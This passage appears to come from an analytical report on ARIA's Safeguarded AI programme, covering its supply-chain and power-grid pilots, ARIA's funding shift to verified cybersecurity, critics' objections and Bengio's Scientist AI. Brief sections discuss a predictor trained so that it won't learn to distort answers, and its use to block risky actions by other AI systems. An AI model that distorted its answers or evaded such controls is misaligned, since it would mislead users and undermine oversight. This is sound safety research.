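In August 2024, Dalrymple asked for proposals challenging the claim that guaranteed-safe AI adds no economic value beyond mainstream AI. He set aside £5.4 million, about 9% of the programme's budget, for around ten teams to run pilots of 12 to 15 months. In a later phase, two to four teams would share a little over £8 million to develop products. He hoped an operator would be using a safeguarded system in its daily work by 2028. Nine teams received funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*.

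A field of application had to meet seven conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Scalable | The same problem exists in small and large versions |
| Known in principle | Scientists broadly agree how things work, and can measure them in enough detail |
| Predictable in principle | Tiny differences at the start don't swamp the outcome |
| In need of high trust | People hold back from using AI because it is unreliable |
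| Free of bias | The data have no systematic bias, or the team has a plan for it |
| Large | Full deployment would be worth billions of pounds |
| Already managed somehow | An existing method can serve as a baseline |

These conditions are much easier to meet for a warehouse or a power network, whose designers know what each part does, than for an open scientific question. The stem-cell networks described earlier would probably not have met them, because biologists didn't know which genes regulate which, but they were useful because they helped biologists decide what to test next. Dalrymple did list epidemiology, climate and weather as possible fields, although weather is the standard example of a system that is sensitive to small differences.

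He had practical reasons for the conditions. A four-year programme can't wait for scientists to settle a dispute, and if a model fails in an unsettled field, it is hard to tell whether the method or the science caused the failure. But the conditions also mean that even a very successful pilot would be weak evidence about the value of formal models in research.

The need for high trust also shifts the test away from the value of world models on their own, because it favours customers who might pay for a guarantee they lack. A planner who only wanted a better simulator would have had a weaker application. Dalrymple did welcome decision-support tools and long-term network planning, where a person would still make the decision.

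A fair comparison needs an existing baseline, but ARIA didn't require the pilots to make such a comparison. It judged them on their test problems, understanding of customers, access to data, evaluation methods and whether they had a credible path to deployment. Dalrymple expected them to write models by hand or find existing ones, because the AI tools weren't ready. Measured savings would have had to come mostly from the later phase, which ARIA cancelled, so nobody has yet tested the sceptical claim as Dalrymple planned.

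### A hundred interviews about medicines

HASH, the developer of the Petri-net editor Petrinaut, led the pilot on biopharmaceutical supply chains with computer scientists from Oxford. HASH describes the work in ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. During 2025, the team held more than a hundred in-depth interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. It also built a library of supply-chain processes, translated them into mathematical models and generated synthetic data. According to HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025), the processes the team set out to model include launching a new product, deciding how much safety stock to hold and dealing with shipments that get too warm.

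The interviewees largely agreed about what was wrong. Experts spend much of their time compiling data, and use spreadsheets and small scripts to fill the gaps between the planning, quality and factory software. The reasons for a decision often aren't written down. Production schedules assume standard times that real factories and lorries don't achieve. Suppose a schedule assumes that all five steps in making a batch will finish on time, but each has only an 80% chance of doing so. If delays are independent and no step can make up lost time, the batch will finish on time in only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of cases.

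A planner could correct that schedule in a spreadsheet, but other findings are better evidence for explicit models. Users who couldn't see why an AI had recommended something often repeated the analysis by hand, so the AI added to their work. Planners also routinely override their software to account for things it leaves out, such as a new tariff or the pandemic's effect on past sales. With a readable model, they could change the assumption instead of correcting each forecast. Many interviewees didn't want full automation soon. They wanted to check, change and approve what a system proposed, and for that they need a readable model more than they need a proof.

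A supply chain easily meets the condition that scientists agree on how it works. HASH had difficulty because companies hadn't written down how they operate. Adrián Puerto Aubel, one of the Oxford researchers, points out that software can derive a Petri net from a company's records, a technique called process mining. If the records show that a quality check always follows packing, the net will include that rule. But if a planner phones a colleague and they agree to ship a batch early, the records will probably include the early shipment but not the reason for it. HASH found that records of such reasons were especially sparse for handling disruptions and allocating limited supplies, where planners arguably need a model most.

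### Keeping a shipment cold

HASH worked out six possible uses, of which the cold chain is the most concrete. Shipments usually travel with a temperature monitor, and staff investigate after a reading leaves the permitted range, often 2–8 °C. HASH proposes to forecast breaches and prevent them. The world model would include conditions at each stage of the journey, possible interventions, how the product deteriorates at different temperatures, and whether other stock could replace it.

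Suppose a pallet is six hours from the clinic, at 6 °C and warming by half a degree an hour. An ordinary alarm would sound when it reaches 8 °C, in four hours, with two hours still to drive. A forecast would warn the driver now, in time to reach a cold store three hours away. If the clinic has a week's supply, the driver should stop at the cold store. If the clinic has nothing left, it may be better to drive on, provided the product can withstand two hours at up to 9 °C.

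The warning needs only a thermometer and a straight line on a graph. A formal model would help decide whether to stop or drive on, which depends on facts that several organisations hold separately. The model's benefit over the next-best tool is therefore only part of the whole system's benefit.

HASH's safety requirements for this use show how hard it is to write a specification. The system must never recommend an action that increases the risk of a breach, and must always detect breaches correctly. No design can meet the detection requirement if a sensor fails unnoticed on even one journey in 10,000. The requirement on recommendations would stop the system from sending the driver on to the empty clinic, even if that was best for the patients. HASH expects its proofs to give a probability of compliance, so it could replace "always" with a minimum probability. It would still have to decide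 how much risk to the product is acceptable to avoid a shortage.

The use closest to infrastructure planning is deciding which factories to build or close over the next five to ten years. HASH would test each proposed network against many thousands of combinations of demand and capacity, much as the Bureau of Reclamation tested its policies for the Colorado River. HASH acknowledges that the model can only estimate probabilities over such a period. The document for ARIA omits a "not" from one requirement, so it reads that the company makes significant investments in supply that is not required. A verifier would have enforced the requirement as written, although any reader would notice the mistake.

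### Gains before any safeguarded recommendation

HASH lays out six steps towards safeguarded automation and expects each to be worthwhile on its own. The right-hand column shows what each step mainly depends on.

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Combine data under consistent names | Access to the company's systems |
| Write down decisions and processes | Time with experienced staff |
| Monitor operations | The combined data |
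| Predict risks and generate scenarios | A predictive model of any kind |
| Recommend actions for people to approve | A model that can simulate the effects of an action |
| Act automatically | A validated world model, formal requirements and a way for people to intervene |

A proof about an AI system matters mainly when the system acts automatically, but an explicit world model becomes useful somewhat earlier, when people want to compare the consequences of different actions.

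HASH's most specific example of an early gain concerns suppliers. A drug company may record quality faults and late deliveries in separate systems, while regulators publish their warning letters elsewhere. HASH says that combining all this already gives early warning of a supplier in decline, before any safeguarded AI recommends what to do. That is very plausible, but it is a judgement, not a measurement. A company can also combine the data in an ordinary database, so in the earlier formula this gain belongs to the next-best tool and doesn't count towards B. Combining the data could still reduce C, because a company that has agreed what counts as a batch or a site has already done part of the modelling.

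This conclusion is more credible because it's unexpected from a team that ARIA was paying to find uses for safeguarded AI. But HASH also sells a platform for combining data, which it offered to pilot partners for free.

Access to data was the most consistent obstacle. Some factory machines store their records only locally, and some uses would need new sensors. Suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share what they know, and companies worry about revealing trade secrets. Several companies were too busy replacing their main business software to consider another experiment. CReDo, the British flood project, had similar trouble with sensitive data. Better mathematics would have removed few of these obstacles in either case.

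Synthetic data let the team build and demonstrate prototypes without waiting for access to real data. But such data reflect their creators' assumptions. If the creators wrongly assume that customs delays are independent, a model built on the same assumption will still fit the data. HASH accepts that proper validation needs companies' own data.

The plan for 2026 was to measure feasibility, safety and impact in pilots with multinational firms. In November, ARIA's web page for the programme Dalrymple founded still described HASH as working with industrial partners to build and test solutions, and gave no results.

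### Savings estimated by consultancies

HASH counted the interviews and companies itself, but took its economic impact figures from others, mainly the health-data company IQVIA and the consultancies Deloitte, McKinsey and EY.

| Use | Estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Cold chain | €4 billion a year lost to vaccine waste in Europe | IQVIA |
| Cold chain | Over $35 billion a year lost to temperature breaches worldwide | IQVIA |
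| Supplier oversight | 19% of organisations put their exposure to a major supplier incident at $500 million or more | Deloitte |
| Production scheduling | 10–20% more output from existing equipment | Deloitte |
| Production scheduling | 30–50% less machine downtime | McKinsey |
| Manufacturing recipes | 10% higher yield and 30% fewer rejected batches | EY |

The cold chain and supplier figures describe the size of a problem. The others describe gains from digital technology or better manufacturing methods in general, and none of the figures comes from a formal world model.

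Suppose better forecasting could prevent a fifth of Europe's €4 billion in annual vaccine losses, or €800 million a year, and sensors with ordinary software could achieve three-quarters of that. A formal model would then add €200 million a year if every company used it, or €20 million if one in ten did. These fractions are only illustrative, and someone would have to measure the real ones before using the €4 billion to estimate what a formal model is worth.

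### Grid equations as a training aid

SAGEflex, a project led by Thomas Morstyn at Oxford, ran from February 2025 to May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*. It dealt with the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that will soon connect to Britain's grid. A central controller would struggle to calculate and send instructions to all of them in time. Each device could instead learn its own rule for acting on what it can observe locally. The University of Oxford says a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting such methods.

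In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) trained controllers for 1,000 simulated homes, each with a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. The controllers had to keep costs low and keep the local network's voltages within limits, without communicating with each other.

Many learning methods treat the power network as a black box. The learner tries an action, receives a score and adjusts. Zhou and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because engineers have had good equations for these networks for decades. Suppose the voltage in a street is 255 V, which is 2 V too high. A black-box learner receives only a bad score. A learner that used the equations might calculate that each kilowatt exported by one house raises the voltage by 0.5 V, and each kilowatt exported by another by 0.1 V. Cutting the first house's exports by 4 kW would then solve the problem, whereas the same fix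 at the second house would take a cut of 20 kW.

The equations have the general form F(v, s) = 0, where s is the power that the homes supply or draw and v is the resulting voltages. No simple formula gives v from s, but differentiating the equation gives the effect of a small change:

dv/ds = −(∂F/∂v)⁻¹ ∂F/∂s

During training, a program uses these sensitivities to work out how each home should change its behaviour. It also keeps raising the penalty for breaking a voltage limit while violations continue. Calculating the sensitivities is slow, so the program reuses them for several updates, as long as the homes' actions stay close to the ones used in the calculation.

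Training took 15 minutes on one workstation and was three to five times faster than with comparable methods. In tests on new data, the controllers' costs and voltage violations were among the lowest of the methods compared. This seems to be the only comparison with rival methods that any of the pilots has published. It is good evidence that explicit equations can be useful without a safety proof.

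However, the three-to-five-fold gain came from reusing sensitivities that the slower methods also calculated, so it doesn't measure the value of the equations. Black-box learners are a better comparison, and they trained much less efficiently. They still need a simulated network to practise on, so this comparison shows the advantage of letting a learner use a model's equations, not of having a model at all.

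Zhou and colleagues tested the trained controllers but did not prove them safe, and guaranteed-safe AI is supposed to improve on evidence from testing. If operators are holding back because they lack guarantees, these results won't change their minds. The tests also used a standard network with 123 connection points, whereas using the method in practice requires a model of the real network. The NERC survey and the unmonitored rooftop panels in Spain suggest that an accurate model may be hard to get. The team modelled batteries more carefully than usual, using efficiency curves fitted to measurements instead of assuming constant efficiency.

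SAGEflex's project page also supports the project's economic case with an International Energy Agency estimate that flexible demand could save $270 billion in network reinforcement worldwide by 2040. Zhou and colleagues give the same figure as the global value of the devices' flexibility, which is a different quantity, and neither is the value of a formal model.

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists one other key output, a way for data centres to steady the grid's frequency by limiting the power of their AI chips. Zhou and Morstyn published it in an engineering journal in 2026. Oxford University Innovation, the university's licensing company, offers industry a similar method in *GridFlexDC*. This may be the work closest to commercial use, but it relies on reinforcement learning, and the offer of a licence doesn't show that anyone uses it. Neither output is the gatekeeper platform that SAGEflex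 also set out to build.

### Other fields, from clinical trials to driving

A second Oxford team, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, set out to check AI systems that run business processes. It planned to use PRISM, a program Parker helped create, which calculates the probability that a random process reaches a given state. Suppose 1% of a factory's batch records contain an error. Software catches 90% of the errors, and a person rechecks a random fifth of the records it passes, catching 80% of the errors in them. The probability that a record contains an undetected error is 0.01 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8), or about one in 1,200. PRISM can calculate such probabilities for processes with loops and far more states.

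Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, announced a project with Yoshida's group on using AI to design them. Trial design can meet the condition that a field be known in principle, even though nobody knows how well a new drug works until after the trial, because the designer can choose the smallest benefit worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement on a scale with a standard deviation of ten points, she needs about 63 patients in each group, and for a four-point improvement about 98. A formal model could check the design against many assumptions about dropout without predicting the trial's result.

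The University of York received £460,000 to study how to safely deploy the most advanced AI models in automated driving, using simulated environments. Driving is difficult to capture in a world model because pedestrians and other drivers are hard to predict.

Mind Foundry, an AI company, worked with the engineering firm WSP on ageing infrastructure. It says the structures concerned are now over 50 years old on average, the age at which deterioration starts to speed up. In advertising Windward Inspect, an inspection product it already sells, Mind Foundry says WSP found that the product cut costs over a structure's life by 48% and reporting time by half. These savings didn't come from the ARIA pilot, and both firms had an interest in them. If they are even roughly right, though, a formal model would have to improve on a tool that already saves a lot of money.

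The other pilots included SAINTES, also on energy, and projects on radio networks and biomanufacturing. By late 2026, none of them appears to have published a comparison with existing practice or put a safeguarded system into use.

Radio networks look like the easiest of these fields to model, because engineers designed every part and can measure the signals constantly. But plentiful measurements also help learned models, as they did in weather forecasting, so the advantage of explicit equations may be small. Biomanufacturing looks harder to model because living cells give variable yields over unpredictable periods. A cautious model might have to allow for a very wide range of outcomes.

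### Running a fair comparison

Interviews are a good way to learn what planners struggle with and why they distrust a tool, but they can't show that a formal model would have prevented any of a company's losses. HASH doesn't report how many interviewees gave each answer, and people who agree to talk to a software company about AI may be unusually interested in AI.

The teams also had reasons to be optimistic. ARIA judged the pilots partly on whether their fields suited the programme, and expected the teams to apply for the larger grants then on offer. No team stood to gain from finding that an ordinary database was enough. The pilots weren't fully independent of each other, since Yoshida took part in at least three and also had a grant from the programme to develop its theory.

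A drug company could test the cold-chain model by dividing its shipments at random into three groups. One would continue as now, another would get combined data and ordinary forecasts, and the last would get the formal model as well. Without the middle group, the company would credit the formal model with any gains that came from the combined data.

Suppose 4% of shipments get too warm with ordinary forecasts and 3% with the formal model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need about 5,300 shipments in each group, or 16,000 in all. It would need more if a single heatwave could spoil many shipments at once. A large multinational could probably run a trial of this size. Major disruptions are too rare to test this way. Instead, the company could give planners records of past crises they hadn't worked on, with each record ending the day the crisis began, and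 compare the decisions they made with and without the model.

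## What funders and critics conclude, and whether such models would be built anyway

The pilots produced no measured savings, so much of the remaining evidence is decisions and opinions. Funders and builders know these tools well, but a funder may drop a promising project for a more urgent one, and someone who has spent years on an idea will rarely call it worthless.

### ARIA's decisions in 2025 and 2026

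Dalrymple's original plan set aside £18 million, about 30% of the budget, for machine learning, with a dedicated team training AI systems to work with the programme's modelling tools. ARIA cancelled this work in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose systems would soon be able to do the work without a special team. He already expected to reject every applicant when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

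His forecast has held up well for proofs, which AI systems now write quickly and cheaply, but less well for choosing definitions and assumptions, where experts still find mistakes. Ammann says the £18 million went to the modelling languages and software instead.

Early in 2026, ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of pilots in fields such as energy and supply chains. Existing pilots could finish, and a few might get extensions. ARIA had wanted the pilots to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI. Customers would receive only outputs that had passed a check against a world model, instead of chatting with the AI directly. This made sense if developers were going to keep their most dangerous models from the public, but ARIA concluded that they weren't. Its programme page gives this as the reason for the decision, rather than how the pilots were going. A successful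 pilot might still have saved a grid operator millions, but it would no longer have served ARIA's purpose.

Funding for applications now goes first to cybersecurity. A call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann keeps energy, transport and supply chains as later candidates and lists scientific modelling as a further frontier, but gives scientific modelling no budget. She leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

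### Doubt or urgency

ARIA's directors may have come to doubt that formal models are worth much to a grid operator or a scientist, or they may have wanted results sooner.

Dalrymple attributes the decision to urgency. He now expects AI to change society sooner than he once did, and says that feedback comes much faster in information technology. A team can attack a verified firewall the week it is finished, whereas a planner might wait ten years to learn whether a power line chosen with a model was the right one. ARIA also decided before it could have learned much from the pilots, since SAGEflex still had months to run and HASH planned to measure its impact in 2026.

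How ARIA spent the £18 million is also evidence against doubt. Ammann still wants a language that can describe continuous and random processes and both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and a firewall needs very little of this. Some of that work was already under contract, but ARIA was free to spend the extra money on something else.

On the other hand, a funder sure that grid models would save hundreds of millions of pounds a year would probably have found some money to continue with them. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, may also have influenced the choice of cybersecurity. She had led HACMS, an American defence programme in which verified software, including some on a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Dalrymple and Ammann cite HACMS as proof that the approach can work.

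Suppose an outsider thought there was a 40% chance that ARIA's directors doubted the models' value apart from safety. If doubtful directors would have moved to cybersecurity 90% of the time, and hopeful but impatient ones 80% of the time, the move should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 43%. The 90% and 80% are guesses, but any two figures that close together would change the estimate little. ARIA's decision is therefore weak evidence about what the models are worth.

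### What supporters count as partial success

Dalrymple and colleagues include no world models in their list of partial successes. Their longer examples include models that scientists would want, such as one of the climate under different interventions and one of human physiology, but each is there to check an AI. The climate model, for example, would verify an AI's plans for geoengineering. The lack of world models in the list means little, because the group was writing for people worried about dangerous AI and chose successes that would restrain it.

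They do give one reason to expect usable models even if people remain unable to interpret AI systems. The rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, and people may likewise find it easier to write down how a system works than to understand an AI that is good at controlling it. This is probably true of a power grid, but it may not be true of an economy, because nobody knows the rules an economy follows.

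Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, answered critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Like the conditions for ARIA's pilots, her reply favoured fields that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic. It therefore supports using formal models for infrastructure much more strongly than for weather forecasting or macroeconomics, which her later thesis also lists.

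Ink & Switch, the lab that hosts the programme's notebook, is more explicit that the programme may only partly succeed. In a funding application on Manifund, a website that finances charitable projects, the lab said the programme would probably miss some of its goals, but that the lab's own software would be valuable anyway. That software includes GAIOS, the shared platform for people and AI, and geolog, a system for shared data that others can audit.

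That is easy to believe, because any team working with AI agents needs to see who changed what. But such software would be just as useful to people who have no world model. Manifund provided the money as an interest-free loan, which Ink & Switch must repay within two years, or repay double if another company buys it. Ink & Switch could repay the loan from later grants as easily as from customer revenue, so the loan is not much evidence of demand.

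HASH says it is still investing in research on AI systems that build world models, part of a strand that ARIA cancelled, because the question matters. It already offers its models for simulation, decision support and process optimisation, and treats safety proofs as an extension. HASH therefore seems to expect customers to pay for models before anyone can prove much about the AI that uses them. A company's own spending is better evidence than its advertising, but HASH doesn't disclose how much it spends or how much customers pay. It also leads the programme's research on how people and AI work together, so it isn't independent of ARIA.

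### Where the critics agree

The critics object more to the guarantees than to the world models. Dickson predicts that formal verification will help make self-driving cars safer, through proofs about the approximate models the cars carry on board. He thinks safer cars will save thousands of lives a year. Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio, but he objects to exaggerated claims about it.

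Dickson also complains that supporters promise failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can be a limit on the probability of harm. Ammann adds that a verifier may prove an upper limit on a probability, or may only produce an estimate that is certain to approach the right limit with enough computing time. An engineer certifying a reactor might reject such an estimate because nobody knows how far off it still is, but many planners would be glad to have it.

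Ammann's best example of a useful model comes from Google DeepMind, which trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber on the bat, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. The example involves no proof, and the approximation had no certified error limit, but Ammann reports that it was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She uses the example to defend guaranteed safety, but it is better evidence for the value of models without any guarantee.

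Her reply about viruses implies the opposite. Dickson had argued that predicting a virus's effects would mean simulating a human body. Ammann answers that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, since a virus that can't enter cells can't infect anyone. But some gene therapies also have to enter cells, and she acknowledges that the check would rule out some helpful ones. A company that sells DNA might accept this, but a biologist designing a therapy needs a model that can distinguish therapies from harmful viruses.

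Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine described in a proof is the machine in front of them. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and trusted hardware. These could show that nobody has altered a model file since its owner signed it, but they wouldn't have caught the errors in the North American survey of power plants, where the files may have been wrong from the start.

In the comments on Ammann's reply, a critic, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. He was also frustrated that advocates discuss closed, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but general AI to argue that it is important. Another commenter replied that the founding paper was less than a year old. Nearly two years later, the programme has working modelling software but apparently no safeguarded system in daily use, so the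 request for a demonstration is still reasonable. The complaint about closed fields matters less to a grid planner, because the grid is one of those fields.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who co-wrote the paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI, is working on a different kind of model. His "Scientist AI" would predict what happens in the world without having goals of its own. He presents it as both a safety measure and a research tool.

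*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which software first rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. If a newspaper prints that a drug works, the data record only that the newspaper said so on a certain date, whereas a direct measurement counts as a fact. A neural network, the Predictor, then learns to estimate the probability of any statement given the evidence. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, so it should not learn to distort them. Ordinary code releases each answer unless the Predictor estimates that releasing it would do too much harm.

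For harder questions, another part of the system proposes possible explanations, and the Predictor averages over them. Suppose a biologist asks whether a drug will shrink a tumour. The system suggests that the drug may block a certain protein and gives this a probability of 60%. If the drug is 80% likely to work when it blocks the protein and 10% likely otherwise, the answer is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

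or 52%. The biologist also learns that a laboratory test of the blocking would move the answer to either 80% or 10%, which makes it a good experiment to do next.

Bengio and colleagues say that such a Predictor would be very useful for forecasting, generating hypotheses and scientific work. That is probably true, but it isn't quite the kind of world model an engineer could audit. She could read and dispute the proposed explanation, but the 60% probability would come from a neural network whose weights she can't interpret. The Predictor also gives a single probability where a Knightian model would give a range, and when evidence is scarce, that probability might depend mostly on assumptions built in before training.

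The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The proof does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, though a scientist would worry about these most. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but they do not give a finished algorithm.

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists. That August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation and said that Scientist AI would help with scientific research and drug discovery. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) reported that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. Two months later, according to LawZero, Canada and Germany promised up to CAD $300 million, far more than ARIA's £59 million.

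LawZero has so far produced mostly papers. One paper on its research page tests whether language models can detect interference with their own internal activity, which concerns safety and wouldn't help a chemist. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first be used to block risky actions by other AI systems. Governments are evidently willing to pay for a project that promises both safety and science, but nobody can yet compare the Predictor with an ordinary AI model on a scientific problem.

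### Who would build the models anyway

Even a very useful world model may not be worth a safety programme's money if it will soon be available from another source, most likely general AI agents. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, by now an old model, rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Dalrymple's reason for cancelling the machine-learning work therefore applies to many of the world models too.

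Agents are less able to validate models. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed findings by several AI systems, but that the cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back is still often anecdotal. A computer can check a candidate proof at almost no cost, whereas a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Cheap agents may therefore leave scientists with many more models than they can test. Zitnik proposes that AI keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. The programme's software could keep this kind of record.

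Science funders are paying for simulation too. The US Department of Energy says its AI programme, the Genesis Mission, grew to nearly 300 research projects in a year, according to *Science*, a news digest from AIAIAI.FYI. An official cited grid simulation that runs 1,000 times faster with AI. A planner could then examine 1,000 times as many futures, though wrong plant settings would affect all of them.

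Companies also sell simulators and digital twins. Vendors will build almost anything customers will pay for, but they have less reason to make their models work with competitors' models or to help customers move a model elsewhere.

| What a planner might need | Would others supply it? |
|---|---|
| Code for a simulator | Yes, AI agents and vendors already can |
| A model of one company's network | Probably, if the company pays |
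| Accurate settings for the equipment | Only the equipment's owner can |
| One language for models from many fields | Perhaps, but no single customer has much reason to pay |
| Ranges where nobody knows the probabilities | Sometimes, though many tools give only probabilities |
| Evidence that a supplier's part meets a limit, without revealing its design | Seldom |

A safety programme could contribute most in the last three rows. Ammann compares the common language with the relational model that Edgar Codd published in 1970, which became the foundation of SQL, the language most business databases share. The comparison is ambitious, but it shows what kind of benefit to expect, because Codd's model gave companies a standard way to store and query data they already had.

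Ammann also wants certificates that a regulator or customer can check without seeing confidential information. HASH found that drug suppliers were reluctant to share what they knew. A supplier might be more willing to take part if it could keep its customers and stock private while proving that its delivery times stayed within a limit.

Open licensing will only partly help. ARIA's tools are open-source or permissively licensed by default, but application teams may keep their work proprietary. A planner could get the editor for free and still have to buy the grid model. Ammann also hasn't settled who will maintain the free tools after 2027.

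Paying for a model can add much less value than the model itself has, because someone else might build it anyway. Suppose a grid model would be worth £200 million, but there is a 95% chance that someone else will soon supply one just as good. Paying for it then adds £10 million on average. Paying for a common language worth £100 million adds £60 million on average if there is a 40% chance that someone else would create it.

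### Who should pay

Safety funders have many other uses for their money. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers model threats directly, by setting out what they fear and why it would or wouldn't happen. The critic in the comments on Ammann's reply wrote that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda". This objection applies more strongly to a better climate model or a cheaper supply chain. Science agencies exist to fund science, and drug companies can pay for tools that save them money.

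Dickson's argument that valuable proofs would already exist if they were practical also applies to models. If a formal model could prevent much of the billions in losses that companies suffer from spoiled medicines, some company should be eager to pay for one. The argument is weaker when the benefits are spread across many organisations, as in the British flood project, because no single company has a strong reason to pay for a model that mostly helps others.

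Funding the tools could also work against some donors' aims. Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use the open toolkit to train their next models in formal reasoning, which would make the toolkit more useful. A donor who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would see that training as a drawback.

Supporters reply that the same tools reduce the harm AI can do. Dalrymple and colleagues consider cyberattacks on power, water and other infrastructure one of the most serious catastrophic risks. Other commenters on Ammann's reply pointed out that better computer security would make it harder for a hostile state to steal a powerful AI model. These are good reasons for safety funders to pay for verified software, and perhaps for models of how failures spread through a grid. A model of biodiversity, which is also on Ammann's list, is much harder to justify.

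The objection applies less to ARIA than to a charity whose donors gave money to reduce the risk from AI. ARIA spends public money and seeks social and economic returns as well as safety, so it can properly count a saving in the supply of medicines as a success.

Funders with different aims could also share the cost. Suppose a modelling language costs £10 million and would be worth £6 million for safety and £8 million for science. Neither funder should pay for it alone, but if they split the cost, they gain £4 million between them. The safety funder should pay no more than £6 million, and nothing if someone else will build the language anyway.

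By this reasoning, safety funders should pay for the common language and for methods of handling uncertainty and checking certificates, while grid and drug companies pay for models of their own operations. ARIA did roughly this, though for other reasons, when it kept funding the tools and left HASH to look for industrial customers. Models of epidemics and the climate have few commercial customers, and safety funders have little reason to pay for them, so these models will probably depend on science agencies and governments.
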